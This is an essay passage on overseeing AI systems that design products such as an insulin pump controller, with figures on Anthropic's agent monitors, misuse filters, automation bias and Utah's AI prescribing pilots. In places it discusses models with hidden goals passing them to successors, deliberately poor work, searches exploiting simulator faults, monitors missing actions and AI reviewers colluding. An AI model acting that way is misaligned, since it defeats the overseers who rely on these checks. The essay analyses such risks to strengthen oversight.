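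Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its products before February 2025, and over 80% in May 2026. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the share was 90% by November, and that the company sees itself as close to a drastic acceleration. Anthropic says that human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, which is the slow step Gwern predicted. Claude now reads every proposed change before it is added. The company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

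InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a team where nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in mind any more, and where one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. People can't take part in a process like that, though they can still guide and monitor it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for both the automation and the monitoring. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. It did none of the work entirely by itself. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal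 records, had Claude investigate how staff did them, and had a separate copy of Claude rate the degree of automation. Models can be biased when they judge their own work, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but that bias would have to have changed a lot in six months to explain the rise.

An automatic monitor checks each agent's actions before they take effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A person spending one second on each decision would need about 32 years without sleep. A second monitor checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review around 50. This is monitoring in Drexler's sense, and it doesn't slow the research much. It is hard to know how well the monitoring works, because a low blocking rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it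 should block, and people review so few of the flagged transcripts.

Anthropic has sped up less than these figures suggest. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this figure, and estimates that making researchers' labour about five times faster would double the overall pace of AI progress. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Staff may have overestimated their gains, or AI may have sped up only part of their work. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain on less than two-thirds of the work makes the whole less than twice as fast. Either way, the work that is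 still slow becomes the next target for automation.

Much of what remains is judgement about which experiments to run. Anthropic tested this judgement on 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point, and another copy of Claude judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a second set, where the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. So people still seem better at strategy when they choose well, which supports Drexler for now, but the gap is closing.

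### Letting AI do the safety research

Bengio objects to letting models that nobody can trust design their successors. A model with a hidden goal could pass it on, for instance through the training data it writes, and the successor might be better at hiding it. Restricting the model to proposals gives limited protection, because a proposed AI system is harder to check than something like a pump controller. Engineers can check the controller against its specification, but the AI system is a huge network, and nobody can write down everything it should do. Anthropic concedes that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Bengio's group would rather use its non-agentic Predictor to help with AI research.

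The usual reply is that AI systems will also speed up research on alignment, meaning how to make AI do what people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this is possible, and very important because human researchers alone may not keep up with AI progress. He sees evaluation as the main difficulty. People can evaluate research by examining the result, or by learning enough about the system that produced it to trust its work. The first method works better for empirical research, such as experiments on models, than for conceptual research, where experts often disagree about what counts as good work.

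Carlsmith therefore suggests automating empirical research first, and using the findings about oversight to make AI trustworthy enough to work on conceptual questions. This could fail if the models deliberately do poor or misleading work, or if there isn't enough time before much more capable systems arrive.

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 fits his distinction. AI agents tried to improve how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The result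 is impressive for empirical work with a clear score, but it is much weaker evidence about research where nobody knows how to write the score, which probably includes deciding whether a successor is safe to build.

### Rules against autonomy

If competition favours agents, governments could change the incentives. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes to prevent systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these three properties or has it under reliable control. A design service could qualify as Tool AI by being general and intelligent but passive.

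His most relevant measure is liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. Everyone responsible for such a system would share the liability, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. Developers who could show that their system was passive, narrow or weak would get a safe harbour and face only the ordinary rules based on fault.

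In the earlier example, strict liability would add an expected cost of 20 to the agent, reducing its value to the company from 110 to 90, so the company would choose the service that only makes proposals. But if the company could pay at most 500 before going bankrupt, the expected cost would be 5, and the company would still choose the agent, which would be worth 105. Liability therefore works badly for disasters whose damage exceeds a company's assets. Aguirre agrees that liability can't prevent large-scale harm by itself, and he wants licensing and court orders to stop dangerous projects.

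Aguirre would also limit computing, to $10^{27}$ operations in total behind any model's output and $10^{20}$ operations per second while it runs. Governments could enforce these limits through security features in AI chips, which only a few companies make. Such a cap doesn't distinguish tools from agents, so it would also restrict a design service that needed a very large search. The cap would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for the same performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for leading models, after five years the cap would allow systems that today would need nearly 100 times the permitted computing.

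The harder problem is defining "passive". Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with little ability to plan, or building oracles that don't answer questions about what to do. Either would rule out a design service, which exists to answer such questions. A law could instead regulate the scaffold and require a person to approve each proposal before anything carries it out. But a client could comply by clicking "approve" every time. This comes naturally to people, as shown by the experienced users of Claude Code who approve actions automatically.

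International competition also makes it harder to keep AI to proposals. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A pause by one company would mostly change who leads. Aguirre is more optimistic because inspectors can count chips. Counting chips helps verify a limit on computing, but a restriction to proposals would be harder to verify because the same model on the same chips can quickly be switched from a tool to an agent.

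A rule for particular products seems more practical. Regulators already examine an insulin pump before it goes on sale, and could require a named engineer to answer for the design. Medical regulators have also begun to loosen human review in stages as an AI system builds up a record. Product rules are harder to apply to AI research, because a model can help design its successor before either goes on sale. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Such evaluators could check whether people still make the important decisions, but only at companies that agree to let them in.

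## What oversight a design service would need

Requiring a person to approve every proposal achieves little if that person can't spot a proposal's faults or has no power to stop it. The insulin pump company would need someone who can do both at seven stages: accepting the request, settling the specification, searching, reviewing, releasing, building and operating. Each stage can fail in a different way, and a problem missed at one stage makes the later ones harder.

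### Accepting the request

The later checks mostly assume that the client wants a pump that helps patients. A service that follows instructions faithfully will also design a pump that delivers a fatal dose on a remote signal, and comparing that pump with its specification won't reveal a problem, because the specification includes the fatal dose. So the business running the service has to decide whom it will work for. It should know who the client is, which patients will use the pump and how the client plans to get it approved. It should stop if the client requires a feature that nobody can give a medical reason for, such as a hidden radio command that overrides the dose limit.

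Requests in biology and cybersecurity can be far more dangerous. In biology, the worst are for help making a disease agent or a toxin, or changing one so that it spreads more easily or resists treatment. In cybersecurity, the worst are for programs that break into other people's systems, spread by themselves or disable equipment such as a power grid. Honest work in both fields can look much like these requests. Vaccine researchers study how viruses escape immunity, and security engineers write attacks to prove that a flaw is real before they fix it.

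AI companies use three main controls. The first is output filters, which are separate models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic has used them to block help with biological weapons since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When it tested an earlier version on about 10,000 artificial attempts to obtain forbidden answers, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by about 0.4 percentage points.

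That is a good result, but when malicious clients are rare, most of the requests a filter stops will still be honest. Suppose ten requests in a million are malicious, and a filter stops 95% of them and 0.4% of the rest. It will stop nine or ten malicious requests and about 4,000 honest ones. Companies therefore also use identity checks. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which opened in February 2026, relaxes some restrictions on security work for people who verify their identity. Access limits go further, reserving the most sensitive abilities for organisations the company has vetted.

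These controls cover only services that a company hosts, not models that people download and run themselves. A verified client can also turn malicious. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends judging risk over a whole series of interactions, because a dangerous project can build up from requests that each look harmless.

A biological design usually goes through another check before anyone can make it, because many companies that sell synthetic DNA screen both the sequence and the customer. But a client can run a harmful program as soon as the service delivers it, so preventing misuse in cybersecurity depends almost entirely on the service's own checks.

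### Fixing the specification

The company's engineers should decide what goes into the specification, together with doctors and people who wear pumps. The main dangers are that they forget something important or that the service steers them towards requirements that are easy to meet.

Drexler proposes to support this oversight with models of human approval, AI systems that predict what people would accept or object to. Developers could train these models on news, history, fiction, law and advice columns, since much of what people write is opinion about what other people did. They could also invite the public to "fool the AI" with difficult cases, then train the models on the cases they get wrong.

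He wants the service to use such models to predict concern and remind engineers of things they had overlooked, such as what happens when a child wears the pump. It would add standard features by default, such as a low-battery alarm, when the models predicted approval. When they predicted disapproval, it would remove options with obviously bad side effects, such as a controller that keeps blood sugar steady by telling patients to skip meals. The service would also question the client and explain the alternatives.

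It can't ask about everything. Drexler suggests consulting people when a model expects them to care about something but is unsure whether they would approve. He gives no formula, but a simple version is to ask when

$$\min\big(q\,L_{\text{in}},\ (1-q)\,L_{\text{out}}\big) > c$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the client would object to a feature, $L_{\text{in}}$ is the loss from including it against the client's wishes, $L_{\text{out}}$ is the loss from leaving it out when the client wants it, and $c$ is the loss from asking. The left side is the expected loss from the service's best guess.

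A service may be unsure whether to include an alarm that wakes patients for a mild dip in blood sugar. If the chance $q$ that the client would object is 40%, the loss $L_{\text{in}}$ from wrongly including the alarm is 10, and the loss $L_{\text{out}}$ from wrongly leaving it out is 30, the better guess is to include it, with an expected loss of 4. If asking the client carries a loss of only 1, the service should ask. It shouldn't ask whether the pump may keep a log of doses if only one client in a thousand would object. But if a mistake would cause a loss of 10,000, it should ask even when the chance of an objection is just over 1 in 10,000.

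The rule works only if $q$ is roughly right, and a model that is confidently wrong will never trigger a question. Drexler also points out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. An approval model will predict that people object to overdoses after exercise, but not that this particular controller will cause them. He expects good approval models to be fairly easy to build for self-driving cars and perhaps impossible for plans with broad effects on society.

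Language models already predict ordinary objections quite well, so the company could use this aid now. Using it to raise questions would be safer than using it to score designs, because a search that maximised predicted approval would find designs that the model wrongly predicts people will like.

Before the search begins, the engineers should see every requirement in plain language next to its formal version, with a note of whether they or the service suggested it. They should also see what the service considered and left out. They shouldn't start the search until they agree on every requirement that affects patient safety and can say how they would test each one.

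### Setting limits on the search

Nobody can review each candidate during the search, so people have to set the limits in advance. The company should decide how many controllers the service may try, how much computing it may use and which systems it can reach. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend treating the model as an untrusted source of proposals and keeping all authorisation outside it. For the pump, the generator should be able to submit a controller to the simulator but not change the simulator, read the hidden test cases or raise its own limits.

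The most likely failure is that the search exploits a fault in the simulator. To catch this, engineers could test the leading controller on a second simulator after 1,000 candidates, again after 10,000, and so on. If scores keep rising on the first simulator but not on the second, the service is probably finding errors in the simulator instead of better controllers, and the engineers should stop the search. They should also stop it immediately if the service tries to access anything outside its limits, and find out why before they restart it.

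### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

The engineers who review the winning controller face a well-studied problem called automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than it deserves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

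Errors of omission can be very common. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

Figures for errors of commission vary widely. Researchers often count the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this measure in its work on pathology. Goddard and colleagues found in 2014 that British family doctors made this switch in 5.2% of prescribing decisions. The doctors used the advice to correct a wrong decision in 13.1%, so they did better with it overall.

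A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had more alarming results. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The 20% and 46% cover only cases with bad advice, while Goddard's 5.2% is a share of all decisions, so the gap between the two results is smaller than it looks.

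Experts doing familiar work may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake or expertise in the task, while the four that didn't find it all used experts on work that resembled their own. But the radiologists were also experts doing their own work, so a pump company can't assume that its experts would avoid the bias.

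People can also trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An engineer who rejects good controllers costs the company money and may leave patients with a worse pump, but does not release a dangerous new pump.

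### What helps a reviewer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. A form that lets an engineer approve a controller with one click but requires a page of reasons to reject it will therefore bias the engineer towards approval.

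*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI even more, and reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. This fits Drexler's proposal that the service report the risks and failure modes of its own design to users and regulators. The report should contain cases that engineers can run, such as a simulated patient who exercises after a large meal, because these are much easier to check than a persuasive account of why the controller is safe.

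Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice also reduces over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs that reduced over-reliance most were the ones people liked least, so a company that chose its software by staff ratings would probably drop them. Engineers can't design their own superhuman controller to compare with the service's, but before they read the service's report, they can write down which hazards worry them, which tests they will run and what results they will accept.

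None of this fully solves the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged an AI system they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is difficult to give them useful help.

The company should therefore measure how well its reviewers catch faults. Airports do this by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. The pump company could likewise mix controllers with known faults into the review queue. If the reviewers caught all 20 planted faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence, and the test would not show how well they catch kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant. If they missed five of the 20, the company would have good reason to stop releasing designs until review improved.

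Utah has tried to write the idea of real review into law. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the state posted a draft on 24 November that defines "meaningful review" of medical AI. A licensed professional has to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Five practices don't count:

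- spot checks that cover only some of the system's decisions
- review that comes too late to change what the patient receives
- a check that the software worked or that somebody filled in the paperwork
- approval by default, in which a decision takes effect unless somebody blocks it
- review by someone who is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed

The same list would suit a design service well. It excludes clients who comply with a rule by clicking "approve" every time, although to identify them an inspector would have to check how long reviewers take and how often they say no.

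Reviewers also respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, 72.9% did. The figure fell to 48.8% when people learned that half of the system's warnings were false alarms. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who looked at the scan only after the AI's warning, and 53% against one who had also read it beforehand. So recording a judgement before seeing the AI's may protect reviewers in court as well as make them more accurate. The results also suggest that a company should publish how often its AI reviewers raise false alarms, or its engineers may be afraid to dismiss any warning.

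### Who may release the design

Once reviewers report their findings, somebody has to decide whether to go ahead with the design. That person shouldn't be the designer or depend on the designer's success. Several industries already separate designing from approving.

Aviation has the most detailed rules. The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sorts programs by the harm a failure could cause. The most critical level has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. The lowest level with any objectives has 26, and two of them need this independent check. Developers must also trace each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. The approver doesn't need to be able to write the program, so this approach should suit designs by AI fairly well.

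Formal separation isn't enough, however. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, and Boeing had not fully explained to the agency how a new flight-control program worked. The program, which relied on a single sensor at a time, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A pump regulator that learned about a controller only from the design service's summary would be in a position similar to the agency's.

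The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence about an automated insulin controller before a company can sell it. Until February 2026, the FDA's quality rules for medical devices also required every design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. The international standard that replaced those rules requires specialists at the review but doesn't explicitly require an independent reviewer, so a company using a design service should still include one.

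Engineers who sign plans for buildings and bridges take personal responsibility for them. The ethics code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign plans outside their competence or plans prepared without their direction and control. An engineer could reasonably claim to have directed the pump design after setting the requirements, limiting the search and choosing the tests, but not after only receiving the finished file.

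Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build AI systems that the law classes as high-risk so that an overseer can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) notes that the Act also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with competence and authority.

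The Act would probably not treat the pump service itself as high-risk, because design work isn't on its list of high-risk uses. If the finished controller is ordinary code, it may not count as AI. European rules on medical devices would still cover the pump. A client who used the same service to plan a marketing campaign or a new chemical process might face no rule that requires an overseer.

Before releasing the controller, the approver should see the exact version the engineers tested, the specification, all the test results and every unresolved objection. If anyone changes the program after the review, even to fix a small bug, it should go back for review.

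### Building and operating the pump

A safe design can become dangerous during construction. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The original plan hung both walkways from the same steel rods. As built, the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper one's connections. The structural engineers did not check the new load before approving drawings that showed the change.

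The equivalent for the pump might be a supplier who substitutes a slightly slower chip. A production engineer should have the authority to halt the line, and should see test results for finished pumps and a comparison of the installed program with the approved one. Software is easy to compare exactly. If any difference could affect a dose, the engineer should stop production and ask the designers again.

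Drexler's last aid is monitoring for unexpected behaviour and failures once patients wear the pump. The company should decide before the launch what result would make it withdraw the controller, because it will find reasons to wait once sales depend on the answer. Suppose 1,000 patients use the pump, and similar pumps cause five low-blood-sugar emergencies a month in a group that size. A month with 12 or more would occur by chance about once in 15 years, so 12 would be a sensible point at which to stop new sales and investigate. With only 50 patients, the company would expect one emergency every four months and would learn very little from a single bad month.

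The monitors should also look for attacks. In 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain Medtronic insulin pumps and change their settings, and the company recalled them. American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days, so someone outside the company has a chance to notice a pattern.

Monitoring protects people only if the company can undo a release. It can recall a pump or restore its previous program, but it couldn't recall an engineered bacterium. For designs that spread or can't be reversed, the approver has to demand much stronger evidence before release, and should refuse approval if no test can provide it.

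### Utah's prescribing pilot

Companies will want to reduce review once a system has done well for a while. A Utah pilot is an early example of doing this in stages, though it goes beyond a design service because the AI system eventually acts before a person reviews its work.

The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians check a sample every week. The system can choose only from topical treatments that people have approved in advance, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

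The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months, does not count as a state endorsement, and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot. The first stage will add only modest evidence about rare dangers, because even if physicians find no serious mistake in 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%. That rate may be tolerable for acne creams, where most mistakes do little harm, but far too high for fatal errors by an insulin pump. The limited choice of treatments probably provides more safety than the first 100 reviews do.

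An earlier Utah pilot suggests a reason to keep the first stage until the results come in. Since early 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Before the launch, company data showed that the system matched doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

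Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that, in the first five months of use, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, physicians would have objected to about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests, though some of those objections may have been mistaken. But the agreement rate might also overstate the system's reliability, because the physicians worked for Doctronic and automation bias could have made them agree too readily. The state has begun an independent review. In November, *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a practitioner was still authorising every request. Review had not loosened on a fixed date, which was the right outcome.

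The Doctronic pilot also shows what can happen when independent experts come in late. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining about how late the board had learned of the agreement. The board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) defended the safeguards, which include automatic referral to a physician and a right for patients and pharmacists to request human review. Nolla, by contrast, worked with the board before launching.

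Under Utah's draft law, neither of Nolla's later stages would count as meaningful review, since one checks prescriptions after the fact and the other checks only a sample. The draft would allow such systems only under a temporary contract with the state, and would treat whoever controls one as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. This seems a reasonable way to loosen review, because the state admits that review is weaker and holds the company more responsible in return.

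Stages like these suit services that make many similar, low-risk decisions. A pump company might commission one controller a year, so a record of 100 designs would take a century. A good record would also be weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal, because a model with one could behave well while people were reviewing everything.

### Does safety belong to the whole system?

Most of these conditions concern people, contracts and tests rather than the AI model, and Singhal argues that those deserve the attention. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its users and foreseeable misuse. AI developers' safety frameworks mostly check whether a model stays within limits that the developer wrote. Singhal calls that security, and compares it to locking a gun in a safe, which stops strangers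 from using it but doesn't stop its owner from shooting someone. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly describe safety as a property of the whole deployment. They warn that human review can remain officially in place after reviewers have lost the time, evidence or authority to do it.

The pump example supports this view, because the same controller could be safe for adults with a working alarm but deadly for small children without one. Testing the model that designed the controller would not reveal this difference.

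The model itself still matters, because the system around it can make up for its faults only as far as the other parts can detect them. Copies of a model share its defects, as Singhal notes, so using one model at every stage weakens several checks at once. And where people have no good test of a design, as with a 20-year health plan, they depend mostly on the model's honesty and competence.

Spreading safety over many parts can also leave nobody responsible. Singhal describes the "moral crumple zone", a human operator who takes the blame for a machine they could barely control. An engineer who signs fifty AI designs a day would be in that position. To avoid this, the company should name one person for each stage who can stop the work, and give that person enough time to use that power. Contracts should make the business that runs the service liable for faults a careful client couldn't have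 found.

### Which conditions people can meet now

The table shows how far a careful company could meet each condition for an insulin pump at the end of 2026, and where other designs would be harder.

| Stage | Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Identity checks, access limits and filters against misuse | Partial | They cover hosted services only, and honest work can resemble dangerous work |
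| Specification | Questions about missing or conflicting requirements | Available | Language models can raise them, but people have to answer |
| Specification | Models of approval that catch every serious concern | Partial | They predict common objections well but not unforeseen effects |
| Search | Fixed limits, isolated tests and complete records | Available | Ordinary software can enforce them |
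| Search | A second evaluator that makes different mistakes | Partial | Simulators of patients often share assumptions |
| Review | Proof that the program respects a dose limit | Available | The proof doesn't show that the limit is right |
| Review | Reviewers with enough time, evidence and authority | Partial | A company can provide them, but few laws require it for design work |
| Review | A known miss rate for human reviewers | Partial | Planted faults measure only the kinds of fault people can think of |
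| Review | AI reviewers with proven independence | Missing | Models share many errors, and nobody has measured how they would collude |
| Release | An approver who is independent of the designer | Available | Device regulators do this, but most social plans and new AI systems have no equivalent |
| Building | A match between the approved and installed programs | Available | Engineers can compare them exactly |
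| Operation | Monitoring, a stopping rule and a way to recall the design | Available | This fails for organisms that spread and for plans that people can't reverse |
| All stages | A named person who can stop the work, and clear liability | Partial | Contracts can arrange it, but the law on AI design services is unsettled |
| All stages | Assurance that the model has no hidden goals | Missing | No training method or test can yet establish this |
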